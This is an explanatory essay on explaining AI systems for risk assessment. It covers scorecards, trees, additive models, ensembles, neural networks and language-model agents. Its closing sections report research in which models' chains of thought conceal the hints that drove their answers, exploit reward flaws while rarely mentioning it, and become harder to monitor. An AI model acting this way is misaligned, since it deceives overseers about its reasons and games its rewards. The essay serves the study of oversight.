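# Explainability across AI systems and the assessment of risk in high-liability industries

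## What does it mean to explain an AI system, and to whom?

Explainability is how far people can find out how and why an AI system gives its outputs, either by reading the system itself or by examining it with a separate method. It varies a great deal between systems. A clerk can check every step of some credit scorecards by hand, while the engineers who built a system for reading chest X-rays may be unable to tell a doctor why it flagged one patient's lung but not another's. This difference matters most to organisations that have to pay for mistakes. If a hospital, a bank or a carmaker can follow neither a system's decisions nor the grounds for its accuracy, it will struggle to judge how much risk it is taking. The chip designer Arm makes this point about "high-liability industries" in its statement on trustworthy AI. How far the point holds depends on what has to be understood and who has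 to understand it.

### Models, features and parameters

At the core of such a system is a model, a procedure that turns inputs into an output. Each input variable is a feature. The numbers inside the procedure that settle how much each feature counts are its parameters. An invented scorecard for loans shows all of these at once. With income and debt in thousands of pounds, the bank computes

score = 2 × income − 1 × debt − 20 × missed payments

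and lends to anyone who reaches 50. Income, debt and missed payments are the features, and 2, −1 and −20 are parameters, as is the pass mark of 50.

A bank could choose those numbers by hand. In machine learning, developers instead collect past cases (here, old loans with a record of who repaid) and run a procedure, called training, that adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit the records well. Developers choose the general form of the model, the training procedure and the data, but they typically do not decide the parameter values, as the philosopher Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. This hardly matters for a model with four parameters, since anyone can look at the values afterwards, but some language models have many billions of parameters.

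### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

The scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning a person can read and follow its structure. For example, an applicant who earns £40,000, owes £15,000 and has missed one payment scores 80 − 15 − 20 = 45. The bank refuses the loan because the score is five points below the pass mark, and the calculation itself explains the refusal.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Such methods can work on models that nobody can read. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, explains that many of them need no knowledge of the model's insides, only a record of its outputs for chosen inputs. A common type is the counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the features that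 would have reversed the outcome. For example, a refused loan applicant would have got the loan with £2,500 more income, or with £5,000 less debt.

Writers on AI use "explainability" and "interpretability" in conflicting ways. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how it got there. They note that NIST used the two words the other way round in a 2023 publication, and many researchers treat them as synonyms. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's assurance that a product is "explainable" without asking whether people can read the model or only query it. Even then, the answer may be a matter of degree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that a supervisor's verdict will often be "yes, to a certain extent".

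Explanations also differ in how much they cover. The sum for the refused applicant is a local explanation because it accounts for one decision, while the formula is a global explanation because it accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole. With an interpretable model, anyone can get the local explanation from the global one by putting an applicant's figures into the formula. With a model that nobody can read, a bank might learn correctly that income matters most on average and still not know that a missed payment led to this refusal. A good explanation of this refusal may also not help explain the next one.

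### Convincing explanations and correct ones

An explanation can persuade people without being true. The standard statement of the problem is by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* distinguish plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness (also called fidelity), or how accurately it reflects what the model computes. They give the example of a program trained on human-written explanations to produce similar text for another model's decisions. The text will probably read well, but nothing in how it is produced ties it to how the other model reached its decision. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case of all if a judge relied on it when weighing a prediction that a defendant would reoffend.

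An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model, so helpfulness is not a sufficient test. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that is meant to highlight the words a model relied on, but instead highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the tool than without it because sensible-looking highlights go with right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. People also cannot judge fidelity by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who knew the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

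When the explanation is itself a small model, such as a short decision tree built to imitate a large model, a simple measure of its fidelity is the share of cases in which the two agree. If the tree matches the large model on 950 of 1,000 loan applications, its fidelity is 95%. For the other 50 applications, the tree's reasons cannot explain the large model's decision, because they lead to a different one. For the 950, the two models may have reached the same decision for different reasons, which the score cannot detect. Better measures exist, but they rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes measuring fidelity as an open problem.

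Fidelity is also separate from whether the decision was right, as Phillips and colleagues stress. Suppose the bank refused the loan because its records wrongly showed a missed payment. The decision is wrong, and the applicant needs a true explanation of it to have the record corrected. A false explanation of a correct decision does damage that is harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to look into it.

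### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), distinguished three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, because most people cannot read code or statistics. The third arises from how machine-learning algorithms work and the scale at which they operate.

The scorecard above would be opaque in the first way if the bank refused to publish it, and in the second way to an applicant who could not follow the arithmetic. Ordinary remedies such as a contract clause, a court order or a hired expert can remove both obstacles. The third kind of opacity remains even when an expert has full access. One example is a fraud-detection system in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), which scores bank payments with 250 decision trees that draw on 87 features. Each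 tree has at most six questions in a row, so anyone can follow a single tree. But the score for a payment adds up the results of all 250, and so can depend on as many as 1,500 answers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can keep track of about seven rules. For neural networks, Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that one could always print out every internal number, but this complete and truthful record would be useless for all but trivial problems.

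A system is opaque in the strict sense when people cannot follow its path from input to output even with full access. Zednik prefers a looser notion, taken from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know the elements that would explain it. On this view, no system is opaque in itself. The looser notion suits opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill, which can be remedied by changing who examines the system or what they know. Humphreys also has a stricter version, in which the person could not learn those elements with the time, money and computing power available. This is close to Burrell's third form, and it implies that what counts as opaque can change as methods of analysis improve.

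In practice, these forms of opacity occur together. In a survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half the respondents only partly understood the AI they used because they used other companies' models. Some of that lack of understanding is probably due more to contracts than to the models' mathematics.

### One refused loan, five audiences

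If opacity can be relative to a person, so can explanation. In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett and colleagues distinguished six roles around a machine-learning system, from the people who create it to those whose data trained it. Zednik examined several of these roles using the example of a system that estimates the risk of a loan. Suppose the bank has replaced its scorecard with an opaque model and has refused our applicant because of the model's output.

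The developer wants to know whether the refusal is a fault and, if so, where to intervene. For this, the developer needs details about the internal quantities that produced the result and the data behind them, and these can be in technical language. The same details do little to help someone contest the decision. Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) found this gap between developers' and lawyers' ideas of what an explanation is.

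The validator independently checks that the model is sound and fit for its intended use, and one refusal is too little evidence for that. The validator needs to know which relationships the model relies on across all applicants, whether those relationships make sense, and which kinds of people the training data include too few of. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) accordingly matches global explanations to developers and validators, and local ones to the staff who use a system and the people subject to it.

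A regulator may accept that a model is accurate and still object to how it achieves that accuracy. Zednik gives the example of a system that has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. A single file is unlikely to reveal this, so the regulator has to look for a pattern across many decisions. The regulator must also be able to re-examine any individual decision. For this purpose, *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* lists tamper-evident logs, from which an examiner can reconstruct a decision long after it was made.

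The applicant wants a narrower explanation that gives the main reasons in ordinary words and shows what would change the result. US credit law already requires lenders to give specific principal reasons for a refusal, as MITRE's *Better Practices for Explainable Decisions* describes. A counterfactual works well here if it is true. If it is merely plausible, an applicant may pay off £5,000 of debt because of it and the bank may still refuse.

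If the applicant sues, the court has to establish what actually produced the refusal on that day. Sheh and Monteath hold that forensic and compliance work requires the system's true reason, whereas for a service robot explaining a detour, for example, it may be better to give a reason the user will readily accept. The court needs an explanation that is both highly faithful to the system and in plain language, and these are hard to combine. Phillips and colleagues note that a detailed explanation may be accurate but inaccessible to its audience, while a simple one leaves things out. An explanation that satisfies a data scientist "may confuse a judge", according to *What explainable AI is, why it matters and how we can achieve*, an article on the OECD's AI site.

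Going back to the scorecard would not meet all five needs either. The formula shows that a missed payment lowers the score by 20 points, but not why 20 is the right number, which a validator would ask first. Sheh and Monteath make this distinction between explaining how a model used its features and explaining how the training data produced the model, and they found in 2018 that research had largely neglected the second. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on unifying explanation methods, similarly concludes that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc account automatically gives recipients what they need.

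### Risk and high-liability industries

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), a definition that has applied since 2 February 2025. This is incomplete for an assessor because it treats both quantities as known. Phillips and colleagues use a definition from risk management that centres on uncertainty, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list uncertainty about inputs, methods and assumptions among the factors that banks must weigh when they rate a model's risk. Risk is therefore the likelihood and severity of harm together with the uncertainty about both.

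Two hypothetical diagnostic systems are each used on 100,000 patients a year, and the best estimate for each is ten serious injuries. The evidence supports a range of 8 to 12 injuries for the first system and 1 to 200 for the second. An insurer would be mistaken to charge the hospitals using them the same premium, and a hospital that set aside money for ten claims would be safe with the first system but could be ruined with the second.

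A high-liability industry is one in which a wrong decision can cause serious harm or loss for which someone is legally liable. Medicine and carmaking qualify because a missed tumour or a brake failure can kill someone, and the family can sue. Lending is a less obvious case because the harm is not physical. According to a white paper from the Frankfurt finance institute SAFE, credit decisions can alter the course of a life and face legal scrutiny, and bad scoring on a large scale can weaken a bank or even the financial system.

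Opacity alone does not put a system in this class. A spam filter may be as hard to understand as a tumour detector, but *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters among the applications that pose no particular risk. Being used in a hospital or a car is not enough either. Software that selects a driver's next song can go unexplained with very little harm, even if it runs in the same car as the software that controls the brakes.

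## Why are some kinds of AI easier to explain than others?

How well people can explain a model depends largely on its model class, the family of models that share its form, such as decision trees or neural networks. Training sets the parameters, but the class determines what an assessor finds when inspecting the model, such as a handful of rules, a set of curves or several million numbers.

### Rules and short decision trees

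A short rule list is about as readable as a model can be. Suppose a bank records three yes/no features of each loan applicant: a missed payment, high debt and a short credit history. It then decides as follows:

1. If the applicant has a missed payment and high debt, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has a missed payment and a short history, refuse.
3. Otherwise, lend.

In a rule list, the first rule that fits an applicant decides the case and explains the decision. A decision tree arranges similar rules as branches, where each branch point tests a feature and each path ends in a leaf that gives the outcome. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that anyone can turn a tree into a rule list by writing out each path as a rule. The path an applicant takes is a local explanation of that decision, and the whole tree is a global explanation of the model.

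People can no longer understand a model by reading it once it grows well beyond the seven or so rules they can keep track of. In a long rule list, rule 40 also applies only to applicants whom the first 39 rules did not catch, so nobody can understand it without reading those rules too.

Some of this length comes from the training method rather than the problem. The usual methods grow a tree from the top down, picking the most promising test at each point and never replacing a bad one. On one standard dataset, such a method produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69% of new cases correctly. A newer method, which searches for the best balance of accuracy and size, found a tree with nine leaves that classified 73% correctly. These searches are slow, though. According to Rudin and colleagues, in 2021 they could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes/no features in about ten minutes,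 and the time often grew exponentially with the number of features.

### Linear models and scorecards

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A scorecard is a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers. The bank could replace its three rules with this one, in which points count against the applicant:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payment | 3 |
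| High debt | 2 |
| Short credit history | 1 |
| **Refuse at** | **4 or more** |

An applicant with all three features scores 6, so the bank refuses the loan. A missed payment plus either other feature is enough for a refusal, since 3 + 2 and 3 + 1 both reach 4. High debt and a short history add up to 3, which is not enough, so removing the missed payment is the only single change that would reverse the decision.

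The scorecard and the three rules give the same result for all eight possible applicants. The rules show which combinations of features lead to refusal, while the points show how much each feature counts and make it easy to work out what would happen if a feature changed.

Doctors use scorecards for the same reason. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one that screens for sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder. It gives 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 for one of at least 40, and it subtracts 6 points for women. A patient with more than 1 point may need a clinical test. A doctor can add these points at the bedside, but weights such as 53.2 and −61.8 would make that much harder. Developers cannot always get usable whole numbers by rounding, though. If a model has two large weights and dozens of weights around 0.3, rounding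 sets all the small ones to zero and loses their combined effect.

The main weakness of linear models is that they cannot represent interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Suppose high debt is a bad sign in applicants with short credit histories but a good sign in those with long ones, perhaps because other lenders have trusted them with large loans. A scorecard that assigns a single number of points to high debt would be easy to read, but it would be wrong about at least one of the groups.

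### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here x₁ to xₚ are the features, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that turns the value of one feature into a contribution. E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability that an applicant will default. The function g converts that probability to a scale where contributions can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds. For example, suppose the constant is −3 and an applicant's income contributes −0.5, debt +1.2 and missed payments +1.3. The total is −1, which corresponds to a default probability of about 27%.

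This sum is an exact local explanation. Plotting each curve gives a global one. A plot might show, for example, that risk rises steeply up to £20,000 of debt and then levels off, which a single weight could not express. A scorecard is a special case in which every curve is a staircase with whole-number steps.

The main modern form is the explainable boosting machine, which researchers at Microsoft developed. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes a training procedure that fits a small decision tree to one feature to reduce the remaining errors, does the same for each of the other features in turn, and then repeats the cycle. This can take up to ten thousand iterations, each making only a small adjustment so that the order of the features hardly matters. The finished model may contain thousands of trees, but because each tree uses only one feature, all the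 trees for debt add up to one curve for debt, and nobody has to read them separately.

Explainable boosting machines can also include terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for interactions between two features, and a reader can view each term as a heatmap. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) points out that these terms make the model harder to understand. There could also be thousands of them, since the 87 features in the fraud-detection system described earlier form 3,741 pairs. The training procedure therefore keeps only the most important pairs.

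Curves can also mislead a reader when features are related. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated artificial data from a known formula, so they knew which three features directly affected the outcome. An additive model trained on those three had an average error of 0.528. When they replaced one of the three with a closely related feature, the error was 0.539, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. The two models therefore predict about equally well using different features. Each set of curves correctly describes what its model computes, but an assessor can't tell from either set which feature matters in the world. Scorecards have the same problem.

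The curves may also make no sense to someone who knows the field. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate version first and then letting an expert remove or add terms, even if that makes the model less accurate. The expert can do this only because each term is visible separately.

### Random forests and boosted trees

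Random forests and boosted trees are ensembles, models that combine the outputs of many smaller models. A random forest consists of decision trees that are each trained on a different random sample of the cases, and it outputs the majority result. In boosted trees, each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the model adds up their outputs.

An explainable boosting machine is also built from boosted trees, but an ordinary boosted tree can test several features along one path. In the fraud-detection system, a path can have six tests, so the effect of a payment's size might depend on five other features in one tree and a different five in the next. The trees therefore do not add up to one curve per feature. Heatmaps of feature pairs would not be enough either, and 87 features form 105,995 groups of three.

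An assessor can still count how often the trees test each feature. The count gives a rough idea of which features the model relies on, but it doesn't show whether a large payment raised or lowered a particular customer's score.

### Deep neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, then adds the products and a constant. In many networks, the unit then replaces any negative result with zero. A deep network has many layers.

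A single unit can represent an interaction. With a missed payment and high debt each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the unit

max(0, missed payment + high debt − 1)

gives 1 if the applicant has both and 0 otherwise. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use units like this one to prove that a network can reproduce any formula made of "and", "or" and "not". It is easy to read this unit because its weights are round numbers and its inputs have names. In a trained network the weights are rarely round, and a unit in the tenth layer receives its inputs from units in the ninth, which have no names.

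Image models are hard to explain partly because their inputs mean little individually. Each column of a loan file means something on its own, but an X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million features, and each is only the brightness of a dot. A radiologist could learn nothing even from a linear model's weights, because each weight applies to a single pixel. Using fewer features helps a lot with loan files but not with images. Rudin and colleagues doubt that anyone would call an image model interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

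Some researchers recommend networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and display the matches. A radiologist can then judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant, although a neural network still calculates how similar the parts are. Language models, which are also neural networks, raise further problems because they can produce accounts of their own reasoning.

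### Training that rewards only accuracy

Developers often train models to be accurate and nothing else, so the training procedure will accept any amount of size and interaction that reduces the error. Rudin and colleagues write the alternative as a formula. The procedure should choose the model f that minimises

average error of f + C × interpretability penalty of f

The penalty might be the number of leaves in a tree or the number of features that carry points. The constant C sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a simpler model. If C is 0.01 and the penalty is the number of leaves, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases. If C is zero, a thousand extra leaves are worthwhile if together they correct one more case.

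Developers can also impose strict conditions on a model, such as requiring that the estimated risk never fall as missed payments rise. Such conditions can make training much harder, and the developer has to know what readers will find understandable. Rudin and colleagues expect this to take several rounds with experts in the field. So the use of an opaque model isn't evidence that the problem needed one, since the developer may never have tried to build an understandable one.

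### The cost of computing an explanation

Until 2020, the ranking of model classes by readability was mostly folklore. Barceló and colleagues tested it mathematically by asking how much work a computer must do to answer a given question about a model's decision. If the work is fundamentally greater for one class than for another, they count the first class as less interpretable with respect to that question. They studied three questions, all for models with yes/no features and yes/no outcomes. For the applicant with all three features, the scorecard gives these answers:

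- **Smallest change that flips the decision:** one feature, the missed payment.
- **Smallest sufficient reason**, the smallest set of the applicant's features that guarantees the decision whatever the others are: two features, such as the missed payment and high debt.
- **Share of completions accepted**, the proportion of possible applicants who would get the loan if some features are fixed and the rest can vary: one in four if only the missed payment is fixed, because the bank would then lend only to someone with neither of the other two features.

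With three features, a person can check all eight cases by hand. With 30 features there are 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion, and a computer that checks a million a second needs 18 minutes. With 60 features it would need more than 36,000 years. Checking a model with many features is therefore practical only if there is a shortcut that avoids going through every case.

A computer can find the smallest change that flips a scorecard's decision by removing the features with the most points first until the decision flips. This takes hardly any longer with 60 features than with 30. Computer scientists call such a problem solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

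For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows how to find one without an enormous amount of work in the worst cases. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, compare this to a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. With 30 features, the computer might have to try most of the billion cases before finding one that works. A #P-complete problem requires counting how many of the billion cases work, and researchers believe that such problems are harder still. These results assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that no general shortcut exists. Most computer scientists believe this, but as of late November 2026 nobody had published a proof.

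Barceló and colleagues proved the following results. "Easy" means solvable in polynomial time. A tree-like diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, but no path tests the same feature twice.

| Question | Tree-like diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the decision | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Easy | Believed harder than NP-complete |
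| Share of completions accepted | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Neural networks are never easier to explain than the other two classes and are usually harder, which supports the folklore. The smallest sufficient reason is especially hard to find because the computer has to search for the right set of features, and even checking one proposed set may require trying every combination of values for the remaining features. Depth also makes neural networks harder to explain. Under a further standard assumption, and for networks with weights of limited precision, Barceló and colleagues proved that the smallest change is harder to find with 36 layers than with six.

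Neither trees nor linear models are clearly easier to explain. An applicant's path through a tree gives a sufficient reason for the decision, but it may be longer than necessary, and finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard. Suppose the bank's tree tests debt, then history, then missed payments. The refused applicant's path lists all three features, although two would suffice. To shorten the list as much as possible, the computer has to find the smallest set of features that rules out every path to acceptance, and a large tree has a huge number of sets to try.

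Counting is the difficult part for linear models, but it is much less of a problem for real scorecards because their points are small whole numbers. A computer can go through the features one at a time and record how many combinations give each total. If 30 features carry at most 10 points each, it tracks no more than 301 totals instead of checking a billion cases. Barceló and colleagues proved that counting remains #P-complete for neural networks even when the weights are small whole numbers.

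The theory has clear limits, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that it is the definitive notion of interpretability. It concerns the worst cases, so many actual models may be easier to handle than the table suggests. It covers only explanations of single decisions, and its ranking depends on which questions one asks. Most importantly, being able to compute an explanation does not mean a person can understand it. A scorecard with 10,000 features counts as easy for two of the three questions, but nobody could understand it as a whole. A neural network with ten yes/no features has only 1,024 possible inputs, so a computer can answer all three questions by listing them, even if nobody can understand the network itself.

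### Hard questions about readable models

Later work extended the theory to explanations of whole models. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) looked for the smallest set of features that settles the decision for every possible applicant. This is easy for decision trees but hard for linear models, the reverse of the result for a single applicant. In the bank's scorecard, a short history is worth only one point, so it matters only if an applicant's other points add up to exactly 3. A missed payment alone is worth 3 points, so this can happen. With many features and large, uneven point values, it can be very hard to tell whether any combination reaches the right total.

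How hard an ensemble is to explain depends mostly on how many models it combines. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved that finding the smallest change and counting completions both remain hard even if every tree is tiny, when the number of trees is unlimited. Both become manageable if the number of trees is small and fixed. The work grows roughly as mᵏ, where k is the number of trees and m is the number of leaves in each. Three trees with eight leaves each give 512 combinations. For the fraud-detection system, whose 250 trees can have up to 64 leaves each, the formula gives a number with more than 450 digits. This is a worst-case limit for one method, and researchers also use general-purpose solvers on tree ensembles. Still, Bassan and colleagues advise developers who want explanations to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones,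 although a deep tree is harder for a person to read.

Linear models lose their advantage even faster when their decisions are combined. If a bank adds up the points from two scorecards, it gets a third scorecard. But if each scorecard produces a separate decision and the bank refuses an applicant only when both decisions are refusals, finding the smallest change that would alter the outcome can already be hard. The most useful feature to change on one scorecard may have little effect on the other, so the computer can no longer start with the features worth the most points.

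How hard it is to explain an explainable boosting machine depends on how developers code the inputs. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) proved in *Additive Models Explained* that the smallest change that would alter a decision and the smallest sufficient reason are hard to find if features can take any value in a wide range. Both become easy to find if each feature has a short list of possible values, such as ten income bands, because the computer can then look up the highest and lowest point of every curve. Many developers already group values like this, so a bank can often avoid the problem with little extra work. A regulator might well ask whether an applicant's place of birth can ever change a decision. Even with grouped values, this is hard to establish for any feature unless its curve is flat at zero.

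Some explanations are hard to compute even for rule lists. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) studied a less demanding kind of sufficient reason, which need not be the smallest possible but must contain nothing superfluous. For a single decision tree, this is easy to compute. Starting from the refused applicant's path, a computer could drop the short history, find that the other two features still guarantee refusal, and stop there because removing either would break that guarantee. For rule lists, the same task is hard in general. To drop a feature safely, the computer must check that every applicant who shares the remaining features would get the same result, which can be difficult when many rules overlap. The check is easy for a list of three rules, but a bank with several hundred could publish them all and still struggle to give an applicant a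 reason with nothing superfluous in it.

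## How far can language models and AI agents be explained?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Software produces an answer by running the network repeatedly, adding one token each time, until the answer is complete. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a document store or a payment system, so some of the text it writes triggers actions. Suppose an insurer uses an agent to handle household claims, and it refuses a £6,000 claim for water damage. The reason given in its letter is that the policy excludes gradual leaks.

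The first obstacle to explaining that refusal is the model's size. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, has about 32 billion parameters, and looking at one per second would take about a thousand years. Another obstacle is that the output is open-ended. With a loan model, an assessor can look for the smallest change that flips the decision, or count how often a simple imitation of the model agrees with it. Neither method works well for a letter, which can be partly right, for example by stating the policy correctly but getting the dates wrong.

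Answers can also vary between runs. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. If "refuse" has a probability of 0.7 and "pay" has 0.3, the same claim is paid on about three runs in ten, so an explanation that makes the refusal look inevitable would be wrong.

Unlike a scorecard, a language-model agent can also be asked why it refused the claim, and it will give a fluent answer. But the model generates that answer in the same way as any other text, so it may be the kind of plausible but unfaithful explanation that worried Jacovi and Goldberg. Leaving aside feature-attribution methods, which score how much each input counted, an assessor can look for better evidence in the model's reasoning text, its internal activity and the record of what the agent did.

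### Stated reasons and the chain of thought

Many models write out what looks like their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this text shows how the model reached its answer, researchers add something to the question that changes the answer, then check whether the text mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mention what influenced the models' answers. In one version, every worked example in the prompt had "(A)" as the right answer. In another, the user suggested an answer. When these influences pointed to wrong answers, accuracy across 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the influence.

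The other explanations looked like ordinary arguments. One question was whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". The model produced a correct explanation that this was part of football when the prompt was unbiased, but with the biased prompt it produced an argument that "the eighteen" probably came from American football or golf. A reader who saw only the second argument would take it for a mistake about sport and would have no reason to suspect the prompt.

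Those models are long obsolete, and later ones have been trained extensively to reason before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, Claude's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the more troubling hints, such as an answer that the model had supposedly obtained without authorisation, the averages were 20% for Claude and 29% for R1.

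The experimenters also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were also longer on average than its faithful ones, at about 2,100 tokens compared with about 1,400.

If an agent's reasoning mentions an influence only 25% of the time, the lack of a mention is weak evidence that the influence played no part. Suppose adjusters sometimes leave notes such as "looks like a refusal" in the insurer's files, and these notes cause 200 of every 1,000 refusals. If the agent's reasoning mentions the note in a quarter of those 200 cases and in no others, the insurer will find 50 mentions. Of the 950 refusals with no mention, 150 are still due to a note. Finding no mention therefore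 lowers the chance that a note was responsible from 20% to only about 16%. A mention is much more informative, because the insurer then at least knows where to look.

The hint experiments are a harsh test in that a model can copy a suggested answer without any written working, whereas a long calculation may be impossible without it. An incomplete chain of thought can also still be useful. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether an observer can predict some property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. They consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure. For example, a model that leaves 2 × 2 = 4 out of a long multiplication is not fully faithful, but anyone who knows that fact can still follow the reasoning.

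By this looser standard, chains of thought do reasonably well. The OpenAI study *Monitoring Monitorability* found that observers who read them caught more misbehaviour than observers who saw only the model's actions, and that longer chains were typically easier to monitor. The second finding seems to conflict with Anthropic's token counts. But the two studies measured different things, and a model that has to write out more of its work may reveal more even if some long chains are misleading.

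### Reasoning that is not written down

Researchers from several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models' written reasoning might be a fragile source of evidence. Models could come to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, or gain more control over what they write.

Early results were encouraging because they suggested that models have little control over their reasoning text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tested 13 models on instructions about this text, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases, and often continued to fail after noting in the text that they were failing. A model that can't keep capital letters out of its reasoning probably can't keep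 a bad motive out either, although following an instruction is only a proxy for deliberate concealment. However, Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

The outlook had worsened by November. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined control and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. The second ability improved as the underlying model became better at predicting text, which is usually measured by perplexity. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Developers lower perplexity to make models more capable, but this also tends to make the models' written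 reasoning less complete. Some changes to the network's design had a similar effect.

Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward as a model practises tasks, can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. But in the March study, one small model's control fell more than tenfold during this kind of training. The effect evidently depends on the model or the training, so an assessor can't assume it will be favourable. Both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but Wang and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

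Recent models fit that forecast. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An insurer that tested its agent's chain of thought last year would have to repeat the test after an upgrade.

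The insurer could also make its agent's reasoning text a less reliable explanation through its own training. If a claims department customised the agent by rewarding tidy, policy-compliant reasoning, the text might become tidier while the decisions stayed the same. Cheng quotes a Google safety document about a small experimental run in which training put direct pressure on a model's reasoning text. The share of the model's cheating that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start.

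### Neurons and internal features

Researchers can measure what happens inside the network instead of relying on the model's text. Each neuron, or unit, outputs a number called its activation, which depends on the input. To find out what a neuron does, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. They call a concept that the network has learned to represent a "feature", but that word also means an input variable such as income, so "internal feature" is clearer.

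For years the results were discouraging. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as responding to seemingly unrelated inputs, such as one in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents several unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the network's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. This list approximates the network, so an assessor who uses it still has to consider how accurate the approximation is.

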